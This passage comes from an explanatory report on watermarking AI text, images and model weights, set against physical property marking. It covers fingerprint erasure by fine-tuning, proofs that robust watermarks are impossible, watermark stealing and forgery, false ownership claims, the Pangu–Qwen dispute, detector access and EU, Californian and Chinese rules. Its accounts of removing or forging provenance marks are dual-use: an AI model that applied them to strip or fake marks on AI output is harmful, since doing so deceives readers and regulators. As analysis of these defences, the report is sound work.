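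| KinGuard | Ordinary fine-tuning | Qwen 2.5 | 6,000, 15,000 or 52,000 examples | 87.5%, 37.5% and 12.5% |

The amount of later training probably explains part of the disagreement. On Qwen, the success rate fell steadily as the number of examples rose. Nasery and colleagues found a similar pattern with their own fingerprints, which declined almost logarithmically, meaning that each doubling of the examples cost about the same number of fingerprints. (The Qwen figures are all exact eighths, so the researchers may have used only eight prompts, in which case one forgotten prompt costs 12.5 points.)

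But 6,000 examples is not many more than 5,000, and that was enough to erase the fingerprint from both Llama models. So the choice of model, the layout of the prompts or the content of the training data must also matter. Nasery and colleagues found that a collection of mathematics problems erased fewer fingerprints than a general collection a quarter of its size, perhaps because the problems looked less like the secret prompts.

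How the owner planted the fingerprint may matter most. Xiong and colleagues and KinGuard both fine-tuned a fingerprinted Llama 2 on the same 52,000 examples. The adapter version scored 100% and the ordinary version scored zero. In the original Instructional Fingerprinting paper, the adapter version also kept 100%, even with a single secret prompt, while the durability of other versions varied. An owner who read only the DNF results might choose Instructional Fingerprinting for its durability and then plant the ordinary version, which fine-tuning erased in KinGuard's tests.

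### Deliberate removal

To remove a hidden mark from a television, a thief must first suspect it exists and then find it, which means checking every surface, even with a UV lamp. An owner can make this harder by marking the television in several places. If a thief has an independent 80% chance of finding each of three marks, the chance of finding all three is 0.8³, or about 51%.

A warning sticker reduces this advantage, because a thief who sees it knows to look for a mark. Calvin (2014) describes a label with the same drawback. It measures 60 by 38 millimetres and covers a UV mark to protect it from light and thieves. The label breaks into tiny fragments when somebody tries to peel it off, but it also makes the mark's location obvious.

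Anthropic has announced that its models watermark their text, so people can suspect a watermark in Claude's output without detecting one. In August 2026, soon after the announcement, a developer released a tool that is supposed to remove the watermark. Edwards does not think the tool puts Anthropic in breach of the European Union's AI Act, which requires marks to be robust only "as far as this is technically feasible". She expects most ordinary users to leave the mark alone and unscrupulous ones to evade it. If she is right, detection will work best on people who have no reason to hide that they used Claude.

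A theorem limits how robust a watermark can be. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, call a watermark strong if nobody with realistic computing power can remove it without significantly lowering the quality of the content. They proved that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions:

- The attacker can judge whether an altered response answers the original request as well as the first one did.
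- The attacker can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and a long enough series of them can reach almost any other good response.

The proof relies on the low false positive rate that any useful detector needs. If the detector rarely flags unmarked content, only a small minority of possible good responses can count as marked. Someone who can move freely among good responses will therefore almost certainly end up at an unmarked one. Keeping the key secret does not prevent this, because the attacker does not need to know it. *Sandcastles in the Storm* (2025) restates the theorem in full, with the false positive rate among its conditions.

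The second assumption is more likely to hold when many different outputs would be acceptable. A student may accept any essay that would earn the same grade, but someone who needs an accurate summary of a particular contract has fewer alternatives. The theorem also does not establish how long it would take to remove a given watermark. Zhang and colleagues removed the marks of several existing schemes with only a minor loss of quality, and they expected both assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improved.

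Weak watermarks, unlike strong ones, have to survive only a specified set of changes. They can still help developers keep AI-generated text out of training data and make cheating less convenient. Gowal and colleagues accept that perfect security is impossible for SynthID's image watermark, and tried instead to make the main attacks difficult and expensive.

Planted fingerprints have a similar weakness. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, found that a determined host could defeat ten recent schemes while keeping the model useful. Most of those schemes had previously been tested only against ordinary changes. iSeal, which was not among the ten, still passed 99.8% of checks in its designers' own tests after deliberate attempts to train the fingerprint out of the model.

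### Marking in open-weight models

Anthropic and Google run their own models, so they control the software that adds the watermark. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the people who run the model can use software that picks tokens with ordinary randomness, which leaves no mark to remove. Gowal and colleagues list the ease of turning their separate image encoder on or off as an advantage for engineers, but anyone who runs an open image generator can also leave such an encoder out.

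Researchers have tried to write the watermark into the weights, so that the model produces marked text whatever software runs it. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) reports that such marks survived quantisation and pruning but not fine-tuning. This makes sense because quantisation and pruning are meant to preserve the model's behaviour, which includes the watermark, while fine-tuning is meant to change it.

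A watermark can also wear off unevenly. According to *OpenStamp* (2026), fine-tuning a model to follow instructions can weaken the watermark in replies to instructions while leaving it strong in general text. A developer who tested the model only on news articles might conclude that the mark was intact, even though it had weakened in the answers to questions, which are mainly what many users would ask for.

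*Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) describes a watermark that fine-tuning weakens but merging partly restores. When the researchers merged two fine-tuned models, the detector caught more of the merged model's text than of either model's alone, presumably because both still contained part of the same mark. Even a durable mark would not affect people who choose an open-weight model that never had one.

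### The cost of each removal

A thief has to find and remove physical marks one object at a time. If each item took 15 minutes, cleaning the marks off the 450 items that police seized in Auckland would take about 112 hours, though practice might shorten the job.

Once somebody works out how to remove a digital mark, they can write software that does this to a thousand files with little more effort than to one. The company can respond with a better watermark, but only for new content. With model weights, a single successful removal may be enough, because the person who did it can publish the unmarked weights for others to download.

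## How marks are forged or falsely claimed

Anyone can buy a UV pen and write any postcode on anything. A thief could put a false address on a stolen television, and a dishonest householder could mark a neighbour's bicycle. An old postcode with an X after it and a new one beside it may mean that the owner moved house or that a burglar added the second code. Police can therefore use a UV mark to find whom to ask, but that person needs other evidence of ownership. The manufacturer puts a serial number on an item before anyone buys it, so a receipt that lists the number connects the item to a buyer. A register entry also helps if it predates the theft.

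A forensic marking liquid is hard to imitate because a forger would have to learn the owner's code and then get somebody to manufacture the same DNA, microdots or rare-earth mixture. Guessing a code would not work. If a maker varied 20 positions in a DNA sequence, each with four possible letters, there would be 4²⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) possible codes. With a million registered customers, a random code would belong to one of them about one time in a million.

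Someone who buys a marking liquid can put a drop on somebody else's laptop. A laboratory will then correctly match the liquid to its registered buyer, even though that person doesn't own the laptop. The rightful holder of an AI mark may misuse it in the same way, and an outsider may imitate it.

### Forged and misplaced watermarks

Anyone with the key to a text watermark can put the mark on text that the company's model never produced. Keeping the key secret makes this harder but does not prevent it, because a watermark makes some tokens follow others more often than usual, and anyone can look for these patterns in a large sample of marked text. In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024), Jovanović, Staab and Vechev reported an average success rate of over 80% at imitating or removing text watermarks without the key, for less than $50. They tested schemes that favour a list of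 tokens at each step, so the figure may not apply to SynthID-Text.

Often nobody needs to forge a mark to mislead a reader. If Claude only translates a libellous letter, the translation still has a genuine watermark, but a reader would be wrong to conclude that Claude made up the accusations.

A forged watermark could make a real photograph pass as AI-generated, the reverse of what most people worry about. If somebody put an AI company's watermark on a real photograph of a crime, the detector's result would support a suspect's claim that the picture was fake.

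A genuine watermark can also remain on content that somebody has altered, because a mark durable enough to survive proofreading can also survive a change of meaning. Inserting "not" into an 800-word article spoils at most about five of the 800 scores. In the earlier one-round example, the detector still caught about 99.9% of articles of that length after an editor had changed 40 words, enough to reverse several conclusions. Images have the same problem. SynthID-O's detector recognised 99.98% of pictures after ordinary changes of random strength, so it would probably also recognise one in which somebody had replaced a single face.

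Making a watermark more durable therefore makes this kind of misattribution easier. Feng and colleagues combine complementary watermarks so that a detector can check for tampering as well as origin.

### When signing fails

Signed metadata resists both kinds of forgery. The digest exposes any change to the picture, as well as metadata copied from a different picture. A forger would need the company's private key to sign a new file in its name, and nobody can work out that key from the public key with realistic computing power.

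The protection fails if somebody steals the private key or gets the signer to sign something false. In September 2025, after a photographer found that Nikon's Z6III camera would sign an image it had not captured, Nikon suspended the camera's signing service and revoked the certificates it had issued. (A certificate confirms that a public key belongs to a particular signer.) Nobody had broken the cryptography, but a valid signature no longer showed that the camera had taken the picture.

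Once a certificate is revoked, software that checks for revocations stops trusting it, but readers whose software does not check are unprotected. Revocation can also leave honest pictures signed under the same certificate without a trusted signature. Watermarks lack even this limited remedy. If a company's watermark key leaked, the company could switch to a new one, but because the old mark contains no date, a detector could not distinguish an article the model wrote before the leak from one a forger marked afterwards.

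### Choosing the test after seeing the model

A dishonest developer could falsely claim a rival's model without changing it. The developer could send the model thousands of odd prompts, keep a few that got unusual replies, and train its own model to reply in the same way. It could then present those prompts as secrets that the rival must have copied. The rival's model would pass the test every time, because the developer had built the test from that model's replies. Four matches would happen by luck only once in 100 million tries if the developer had chosen the prompts beforehand, but they are not evidence of copying when it chose the prompts after seeing the replies.

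The usual remedy is a commitment, which fixes the test before any dispute without revealing it:

1. The owner puts the model, the secret prompts, the expected answers and the owner's name through a hash function, which produces a short digest.
2. The owner publishes the digest somewhere that gives it a trustworthy date. Nobody can work out the prompts from it.
3. In a dispute, the owner gives the originals to a judge, who recalculates the digest. If the owner has changed a single character, the digests will not match.

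A dated commitment also helps when a thief adds a second fingerprint to a stolen model and claims to be its creator. The stolen copy then contains both fingerprints, but the real owner's commitment is older. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* that most published schemes did not mention a timestamp, and they knew of no existing model that had one.

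### Tests that innocent models pass

Even with a timestamp, a developer can prepare a test in advance that most models will pass. Liu and colleagues showed this with image classifiers. Slightly altered pictures can lead many separately trained classifiers to make the same mistake, so a claimant can register a set of such pictures and wait for a rival to release a model.

They tested this against six methods of proving ownership, using 100 pictures for each claim. A judge needs a threshold for how many of the claimant's wrong labels a suspect model must repeat to count as a copy. The strict threshold in the table is the lowest score among known copies of the claimant's model, and the middle one is an average over copies and unrelated models. The table's figures are for the secret-picture method that Adi and colleagues proposed.

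| Accused classifier | Highest score of an unrelated model on an honest test | Middle threshold | Strict threshold | Score on the dishonest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs | 10% | 29% | 48% | 94% |
| Trained on ten categories from ImageNet, a larger photograph collection | 15% | 24% | 32% | 73% |
| Amazon's Rekognition, a commercial service that analyses faces | 26% | 42% | 59% | 68% |

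False claims passed the middle threshold for all six methods and the strict one for five. On CIFAR-10, a claimant whose classifier was only 75% accurate could make false claims at the middle threshold against one that was 86% accurate. These experiments did not cover language models, and they assumed that the claimant had training data similar to the rival's. *FIT-Print* (2025) describes the same weakness in other fingerprint tests, and notes that a dishonest developer could claim any independent model registered after its own. The developer's earlier timestamp would then support the false claim.

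A judge can detect such a test by running it on models known to be unrelated. If 90% of unrelated models pass a dishonest test and the judge tries five of them, the chance that all five fail is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000, assuming their results are independent. This check would not expose a test tailored to a single rival, because unrelated models would fail it as they would an honest one. The timestamp prevents that kind of cheating, so the judge needs both safeguards. The judge also has to restrict access to the comparison models, because a claimant who could query them could design a test that they fail and the rival's model passes.

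Accused developers can do little to protect themselves. Liu and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to resist altered pictures, which lowered its score on the dishonest test from 94% to 32.5%, still above the 29% middle threshold in the table. The training also took 3 to 30 times as long and lowered the classifier's ordinary accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1%.

### Letting a neutral party set the test

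The test is safer if the claimant does not write it. Liu and colleagues suggest that the judge could generate it instead. The judge can wait until a dispute arises if the fingerprint is intrinsic, but an owner who plants a fingerprint has to get the secret from the judge before releasing each model, even though most models will never be in a dispute.

iSeal, the fingerprint that asks a model to unscramble text, works in this way, since the registration authority supplies both the key and the texts. Xiong and colleagues kept the encoder that scrambles the texts fixed while they trained the language model. If the encoder could also learn, it might come to scramble text so lightly that an unmarked model could read it, and the owner could then claim almost anyone's model. In a dispute, only the judge sends prompts to the suspect. These rules leave the claimant little room to cheat, provided that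 the authority and the judge are honest.

Xiong and colleagues criticise intrinsic fingerprints because anyone with access to a model can extract them and claim to own the model. A dated commitment to the original weights would answer part of this objection, but the claimant may still be able to choose the inputs for the comparison. *SELF* (2025) shows that chosen inputs can raise the similarity of two unrelated models under the HuRef method from 28% to 95%, without any change to either model. Scores from another method, REEF, also varied with the choice of text for unrelated models, and reached 0.68 on one ordinary dataset. The commitment therefore also has to specify the inputs, the comparison method and the threshold.

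### The Pangu and Qwen dispute

A public accusation in July 2025 had none of these safeguards. Huawei had released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a language model with 72 billion parameters, on 30 June. On 4 July a group called HonestAGI posted a paper on the code-sharing site GitHub, alleging that Huawei had built Pangu from Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller model from Alibaba. Pangu is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parts for each token. A developer can make such a model by duplicating parts of an ordinary one and training the result further, which the paper alleged Huawei had done.

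Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, based the accusation on how widely the weights vary within each layer. For every layer, they calculated the standard deviation of each of the four tables of weights used in attention, the step in which a model combines information from different tokens. This gave four curves running from the first layer to the last. They then put each curve on a common scale and calculated its correlation with the matching curve from the other model. A correlation of 1 means two curves rise and fall in exact proportion.

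The four correlations between Pangu and Qwen were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, averaging 0.927. In a comparison of twelve models, most pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Yoon and colleagues also checked models with a known history and found that the curves stayed very similar after fine-tuning, and after Alibaba turned one of its own ordinary models into a mixture of experts.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the allegation the next day, saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (Reuters, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen*, 2025). Zhang (2025) reported for the news site TMTPost that the accusers had also found an Alibaba copyright notice in Huawei's published code. Huawei said it had referred to other open-source code in line with the relevant standards (Yicai Global, *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations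 Against Pangu LLM*). The notice is weak evidence about the weights, because a company can use another company's code to run a model it trained from scratch.

The standard deviation of a model's weights cannot by itself establish that the model came from another, because it discards nearly all information about the individual weights. The weights 1, 2 and 3 have the same standard deviation as 3, 1 and 2, although every weight is in a different place. Correlation can also exaggerate the resemblance between curves that merely share a trend. The sequences 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1, 2, 4, 5 have a correlation of 0.99, and two independently trained models might both have weights that spread out in later layers. The known cases show that copying can produce a high score, but twelve models are too few to show how often other causes do. Scores within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, so 0.927 was only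 slightly above that range.

Pangu and Qwen also divide text into tokens differently. Yoon and colleagues guessed that Huawei had replaced part of the model to account for this difference, but had no direct evidence.

Similar training data could explain some of the resemblance. In *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, Zhang and Goldstein (2025) trained four small models from two sets of random starting weights and two collections of text. They concluded that models trained on the same text may develop similar attention features even when their weights do not correspond. Their method looks for a correspondence between individual weights and uses a significance threshold set in advance. In the February 2026 version of their paper, they still listed Pangu as "of unclear origin". They count two models as related if both began from the same random weights, so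 a correct match would not always mean that somebody had copied a trained model.

The correlation was a good reason to investigate further, but Yoon and colleagues also wrote that the model's main contributors were probably aware of misconduct, which no measurement of weights can show. A few days later, an anonymous author who claimed to work on Pangu alleged that Huawei had used other companies' models. Huawei declined to comment, according to Inside Telecom's *Huawei Asserts AI Models' Domestic Following Whistleblower*. The original analysis disappeared from GitHub, although The Decoder found an archived copy.

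Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, write that no neutral party could rerun the numbers. Both companies had published their weights, so the obstacle was probably the lack of an agreed procedure and a tester both sides trusted. The modelDNA tool uses the HonestAGI measure as one of four signals and prints the usual range for unrelated models beside each score. If it puts the probability of a relationship between 50% and 90%, it labels the evidence suggestive and does not name a parent model.

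### Why forgery does more damage than removal

If a thief removes a fingerprint, the owner may lose a case but is no worse off than if the model had never been fingerprinted. A false match can harm an innocent person. *LiteGuard* (2026) lists the likely harms as mistaken intellectual-property claims, unnecessary legal procedures and damage to reputation. It treats a match as a reason for further tests and, if necessary, a ruling by a third party. *DistDNA* (2026) adds that an accused developer needs a way to contest the result.

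Forgery also weakens genuine evidence far more than removal does. Suppose that every stolen copy passes a test and that an unrelated model has a 1 in 100 million chance of passing. A pass is then 100 million times as likely from a copy as from an unrelated model. If thieves remove the fingerprint from half of all copies, a pass is 50 million times as likely from a copy. But if claimants rig the test against one unrelated model in 1,000, a pass is only about 1,000 times as likely from a copy. Even a small chance of forgery can therefore matter more than the tiny chance of coincidence a claimant cites in court.

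## Who can read a mark

A mark is useful only if somebody who comes across the item can read it, which means noticing the mark, decoding it and linking the result to a person or a company. A police officer or a burglar with a cheap lamp can do all of this for a UV mark without anybody's permission.

Most other marks divide the work among several parties.

| Mark | Who can notice it | Who can decode it | Who can link it to someone |
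|---|---|---|---|
| UV mark | Anyone with a lamp | The same person, by eye | Anyone who can look up a postcode |
| Forensic marking liquid | Anyone with a lamp | A laboratory, or an officer with a microscope for microdots | The company that keeps the register |
| SynthID in an image | Anyone who signs in to Google's portal | Google, or a partner for its own marks | The same companies, but normally only to the AI tool |
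| Claude's text watermark | Organisations with access to Anthropic's detector | Nobody, because it has no code | The same organisations, but only to Claude |
| Signed metadata | Anyone with suitable software | The same person | The same person, because the note names the signer |
| Planted fingerprint in a model | The owner, or someone who has the owner's secrets | The same person | The same person |

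People send a laptop to a laboratory only when they have a reason to think it is marked. The glow of a forensic liquid gives them that reason, but a text watermark has no equivalent sign.

### Registers of household goods

The postal address system serves as a single public register for all UV marks, but other marks depend on registers that somebody has to run. Immobilise, a free British register, lets owners list their possessions with serial numbers and descriptions, and police can search it when they recover something. Owners don't have to add a mark to most phones and cameras, because the manufacturer has already put a serial number on them. The companies that sell SmartWater and SelectaDNA keep registers of their own customers, and BikeRegister keeps one for bicycles.

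Each register helps only with the items in it, and in North Zealand few householders registered their codes. If a company that makes marking liquid closed and nobody took over its register, its customers' belongings would still glow under a lamp, but police could no longer find out whose they were.

### Public detectors for pictures and sound

Google opened its SynthID Detector to the public on 6 October 2026. Until then, only selected testers could use the portal, and other people had to check files through Gemini or OpenAI's website (Simons, 2026, *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*). Users now sign in and upload a picture, video or sound file. Rijo reports that Google limits daily checks and bans automated bulk checking. The portal returns either "watermark detected" or "watermark not detected" and gives no accuracy rates. It does not accept text, although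 Google also watermarks Gemini's writing.

Several other companies opened detectors during 2026. The EBU, an association of public broadcasters, surveyed them for journalists after the summer. The table shows who could use the main detectors in early December.

| Detector | Open to | What it checks | Whose marks it recognises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's SynthID Detector | Anyone who signs in | Images, video and sound | Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao |
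| OpenAI's checker | Anyone | Images, sound and PDFs | OpenAI |
| Meta's detector | Anyone | Images, video and sound | Meta |
| TikTok's detector | Anyone, as a preview | Images and video | TikTok, CapCut and other ByteDance tools |
| Claude Content Checker | Anyone | Signed metadata in files | Anthropic |
| Claude's text detector | Eligible organisations, in a private preview | Text | Anthropic |
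| OpenAI's text detector | Approved research and academic bodies | Text | OpenAI |

A journalist with one suspicious picture may therefore need to check it on several companies' detection websites. Google's portal should recognise a picture from ChatGPT, since OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes adding SynthID, Google's watermark, to OpenAI's images in May. OpenAI's own checker should recognise the picture too, but it will find nothing in a picture from Gemini, and neither tool will recognise Meta's Content Seal watermark. A negative result from one detector is little evidence about whether a picture came from a company it doesn't cover.

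The detectors also miss some marks. According to the EBU, a Reuters analysis in July found that Meta's detector failed to identify some cropped versions of Meta's own AI-generated images. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping can destroy the signal. When EBU journalists photographed a screen showing a Google AI image, SynthID did not recognise the photograph.

Nvidia has a different kind of detector for broadcasters and news agencies, which looks for statistical traces that AI generation tends to leave in video. Google sells businesses a service that similarly analyses noise patterns and other features of an image (InfoQ, 2026). These tools can recognise content from companies that never marked it, much as a furniture expert may recognise a workshop's style in an unsigned chair. However, the experts who drafted the European Union's rules on marking judged such methods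 too immature to rely on.

### Restricted detectors for text

Each company's text detector works only with its own key. Claude's detector can't test for ChatGPT's watermark, which uses a different method. At each step, OpenAI's method, textGrain, prepares several altered versions of the model's next-word probabilities, which average out to the original ones. The key selects a version, and the model draws a word from it at random.

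For example, "grey" and "overcast" might each have a probability of 50%. One version of these probabilities could be 80% and 20%, and another 20% and 80%. If the key selects the first version, the model will probably write "grey" but may still write "overcast", because it draws the word at random. This randomness allows a model to give different answers to the same question, and OpenAI developed textGrain partly to have more control over this variety. OpenAI watermarks ChatGPT's text in the European Union. Elsewhere, only business customers who build on OpenAI's models can turn the watermark on.

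Anthropic and OpenAI both let outsiders check files but restrict who can check text. Regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, educational organisations and European civil society groups can apply to use Claude's text detector. Anthropic says some businesses that have to check marks on their own Claude output can apply too. OpenAI considers applications only from research, academic and similar institutions. A business that turns on the textGrain watermark for its customers can't check that it is there unless OpenAI separately approves the business.

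OpenAI's reason is "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives" (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*). At a false positive rate of 1%, OpenAI's detector caught about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token passages. It did substantially worse on mathematics. When a quarter of the words were changed, it caught only 17%. In a test with 500 prompts in each of the EU's 24 official languages, it detected 69% of the Spanish answers but only 42% of the Romanian ones. OpenAI can strengthen the watermark for particular languages, and in tests it did so for those with detection rates below 60%.

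A false positive rate of 1% produces many errors when people run many checks. Google reports about a million SynthID checks a day. If people ran as many checks on text and half the passages had no watermark, the detector would wrongly flag 5,000 of them every day. OpenAI raised this problem in 2024, when it had a text watermark but would not release it. The Decoder reported that the company also worried about harm to people who use ChatGPT to improve their English. According to Information Age, OpenAI had already withdrawn a tool meant to recognise AI writing without a watermark in 2023, citing its "low rate of accuracy".

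### The case for and against a public detector

Besides error rates, another reason to restrict a detector is that a public one helps people who want to remove or forge a mark. Somebody who has altered a marked picture can submit it to find out whether the mark is gone, and a forger can test a false mark before publishing it. Both can do this even if the company never publishes its key. A burglar who scrubs a marked television under a UV lamp can likewise see whether the mark is gone.

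A private detector keeps attackers from checking whether they have succeeded, but it also makes checking harder for everyone else. A local newspaper can't easily test a suspicious letter, and a student accused of using Claude can't repeat the university's test. The protection is also incomplete. Zhang and colleagues' proof that strong watermarks are impossible applies even when the key is secret, and Jovanović and colleagues imitated some text watermarks without the key. Secrecy may therefore be less effective at stopping skilled attackers than at keeping them unsure whether they succeeded.

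Google lets people check pictures and sound for its mark but limits the number of checks. If a portal allowed 50 checks a day and an attacker needed 10,000 to work out how to defeat the mark, one account would take 200 days. But a newsroom with 2,000 clips to check on election night would need 40 days. The limit also works only if one person can't easily open many accounts. Google's yes-or-no answers help as well, since a precise score would show an attacker whether each small change had weakened the mark.

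OpenAI has let a few researchers examine its text watermark, textGrain. They include Martin Vechev, one of the three people who showed how to imitate text watermarks, so OpenAI has at least given access to somebody likely to find weaknesses. It also plans to publish textGrain's code, which would let other researchers study the method and other companies adopt it. But nobody could use the code to check ChatGPT's writing without OpenAI's key.

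Signed metadata largely avoids this problem. Checking a signature doesn't require the private key, so Anthropic can offer its file checker to everybody without helping forgers. The checker does show whether the metadata is still attached, but that is easy to find out without it. But pasted text has no metadata, so it has to depend on a watermark.

### The European rules

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies to ensure AI output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. The rule took effect on 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a guide to the voluntary code that accompanies the law.

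The European Commission reported that by 18 November, 266 organisations had signed the code and 103 of those had signed its section on marking. They included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. ByteDance and Nvidia were not listed for that section. The law still applies to companies that haven't signed if they offer AI systems in the EU, and they have to show in some other way that they comply.

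Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, the experts who led the drafting, concluded that no single technique yet meets all four requirements for most content. Signatories must therefore put two layers of marking on images, video, sound and documents such as PDFs:

- signed metadata, with the time where the system has a clock;
- an invisible watermark in the content itself.

Under the code, plain text needs only a watermark, and very short text needs no mark. A picture from ChatGPT has both signed metadata and a watermark in the pixels. Claude's picture files appear to fall short because they have only the signed metadata. The code allows a single technique if the company can prove that it performs at least as well as two.

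A company may also log its output, although a log is not enough by itself. Such a log would be the closest AI equivalent of a property register, and it raises the privacy problem that Aaronson saw in storing everything a model writes. Under the code, users must have control over what the company logs and how long it keeps the records.

Signatories must let people check their marks for free. A company with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for very heavy use, but may never charge regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, educational bodies or civil society organisations. These groups must also have unlimited checks. The general public must be able to check any content it may see.

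The code makes an exception for watermarks in plain text, because detection results can mislead. A company may restrict its text detector to verified experts with a legitimate need, but only until better methods become standard. These experts include police, journalists, fact-checkers and academics. Anthropic's list of eligible organisations closely follows the code's, while OpenAI's is narrower. OpenAI also caps automated checks on pictures and sound, and it does not guarantee a higher limit to newsrooms that apply. Its access rules therefore seem stricter than the code allows, though OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes a phased approach that may become more generous.

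Other provisions deal with problems familiar from property registers:

- A company that replaces its detector must make sure the new one can read old marks.
- A company that closes must give its detector to the authorities, so that somebody can still read the marks it leaves behind.
- A person who runs a check must be able to download a signed record of the result, with the time and a digest of the content.

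The signed record would help the accused student a little. If the university had submitted a different version of the essay, the student could prove it. The university could use the record to prove that the detector had flagged that exact essay on that date, but not that the detector was right.

A detector can also collect sensitive material, such as an unpublished photograph from a journalist's source. Companies must delete uploads as soon as the check is finished, but they may briefly keep a small amount of data to prevent abuse. Google deletes the file and keeps a signature of it for 24 hours. The code also encourages companies to accept a processed version of a file that does not reveal its contents.

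### Finding the right detector

A teacher with a suspicious essay usually doesn't know which company's model wrote it, if any did. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make it easier to find the right detector in at least one of three ways, or in another way that works comparably well:

- **A common way to send queries.** Software forwards the content to the relevant companies' detectors and collects their answers.
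- **A public signpost.** A marker that anyone can read shows which detector to use.
- **A shared detector.** A group of companies runs a single service that recognises all their marks and lets other signatories join.

A common query system could produce many false alarms if it asked every company about every text. Suppose that 20 companies have text detectors, each with a false positive rate of 1%, and that their errors are independent. The chance that at least one of them flags an unmarked essay is

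1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%.

To keep the overall rate at 1%, each company would have to lower its own to about 0.05%. In the earlier one-round example, a detector would then catch about 60% of marked 200-word passages, down from about 89%. The drop would be smaller for detectors that use more evidence from each word, but they too would catch fewer passages at the same overall rate with each additional company.

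A signpost avoids most of this, because the reader consults only one detector. It would work like the glow of a forensic marking liquid, which anyone can notice but only the right laboratory can decode. It could have the same drawback as a warning sticker, because it advertises the mark. A signpost is also hard to put in plain text, since it would have to survive in the same limited supply of word choices as the watermark. Under the code, the solution a company chooses must not weaken its other watermarks.

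SynthID is already close to a shared detector for pictures and sound, because several companies have adopted it. This is convenient for users, but Google controls both the watermark and the public portal. Text watermarking is becoming more fragmented, with a separate key for each company and more than one method in use.

### California and China

California's AI Transparency Act requires companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users to put hidden disclosures in AI-generated images, video and sound, and to give the public a free tool to detect them. Each disclosure must identify the company and the system and give the time of creation, which is more than the European code requires. The act does not cover text, for which decisions about access are hardest. A 2025 amendment moved the starting date to 2 August 2026, the same day as the European rule.

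China's labelling rules took effect earlier, on 1 September 2025. They require visible labels on many kinds of AI-generated content, and hidden labels in the metadata that give the name or code of the company responsible. The rules encourage hidden watermarks but do not require them, so the hidden label may be only in the metadata, where it is easy to read but also easy to lose.

The rules differ more in what platforms have to do. Chinese platforms must check uploaded files for the hidden label and tell viewers when they find one. If there is no label but the platform finds other signs of AI generation, it must mark the content as suspected AI output. From January 2027, California will require large platforms to detect standard provenance data and show it to users. The marking section of the European code only encourages platforms to keep metadata on the files they distribute, and encourages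 AI companies to help platforms build in detectors.

### Scanning at upload

A platform that scans uploads can check each picture for a mark before anyone sees it, without waiting for a reader to become suspicious. A social network, for example, receives every file its users post and could scan them all. Police could check only the stolen goods they seized, and in the earlier illustration they seized 10% of marked items and scanned half of those.

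The public detectors are not suitable for platforms that need to check many files. Google's portal bans automated bulk checks, and OpenAI's programme for higher limits excludes general business uses. Platforms can instead read signed metadata with free software or pay for a service such as the one Google sells to businesses for sorting feeds and labelling media.

Two audits from autumn 2025 found that platforms made little use of the marks. The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with signed metadata to eight social platforms. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was not real, and it put the notice in a description that viewers had to open. Indicator, a publication about online deception, posted more than 500 AI-generated images and videos on major platforms, which labelled only about 30% of them. Both audits took place before the European and Californian rules applied, so labelling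 may have improved since then. The Post's result is still relevant because the platforms could have read the video's metadata without a secret key.

Scanning everything also produces more errors. If a platform received 100 million unmarked pictures a day and its watermark detector had a false positive rate of 0.1%, it would wrongly label 100,000 of them. A person who checks one picture can look for other evidence, but a platform's software may apply the label automatically. Platforms therefore need a much lower false positive rate than individual users do, or they need people to review doubtful cases.

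### Readers for model weights

Model weights have no equivalent of the UV lamp. An outsider who comes across a suspicious model can't run a general test for a planted fingerprint, because each fingerprint responds only to its owner's secrets. The owner has to hear about the model and decide to test it.

Intrinsic fingerprints are easier for outsiders to read, but only if they have both models. Anyone can compare Pangu with Qwen, for instance. But Anthropic, Google and OpenAI keep the weights of their leading models secret, and those are the models most worth stealing. If a thief published a copy of one, outsiders would have nothing to compare it with and would have to rely on the company to identify it.

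No public register of model fingerprints appears to exist. The closest thing is the registration authority that Xiong and colleagues propose for iSeal. A collection of dated digests would not work as a searchable register, because fine-tuning a model changes its digest, so nobody could look up the modified copy.

A useful register would have to hold the fingerprints themselves and run the tests. That would make it a tempting target, since anyone who broke in would learn every owner's secret prompts. Owners could reduce the damage by registering only some of their prompts and keeping the rest for a court case.

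Websites where developers share models could use such a register to scan uploads, as social networks can scan pictures. Article 50(2) gives them no reason to, because it covers the outputs of AI systems, not their weights. Scanning would catch a thief who published a copy, but not one who ran it on a private server.

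## What a mark found later can prove

A match between a mark and a record does not by itself identify a thief. To get from one to the other, an investigator has to establish five things:

1. The mark is present, and the detector has not reacted to an unmarked item.
2. The mark is genuine, so no forger or false claimant put it there.
3. It links the item to a source, such as a household, an AI tool or an earlier model.
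4. Somebody took the item or misused it.
5. The person under suspicion did so.

The mark can only help identify the source. Evidence of wrongdoing and of who was responsible has to come from elsewhere.

| Step | UV mark on a laptop | Claude's watermark in an essay | Planted fingerprint in a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | An officer can read a postcode under a lamp | The detector's score passes its threshold | The suspect model gives the secret answers |
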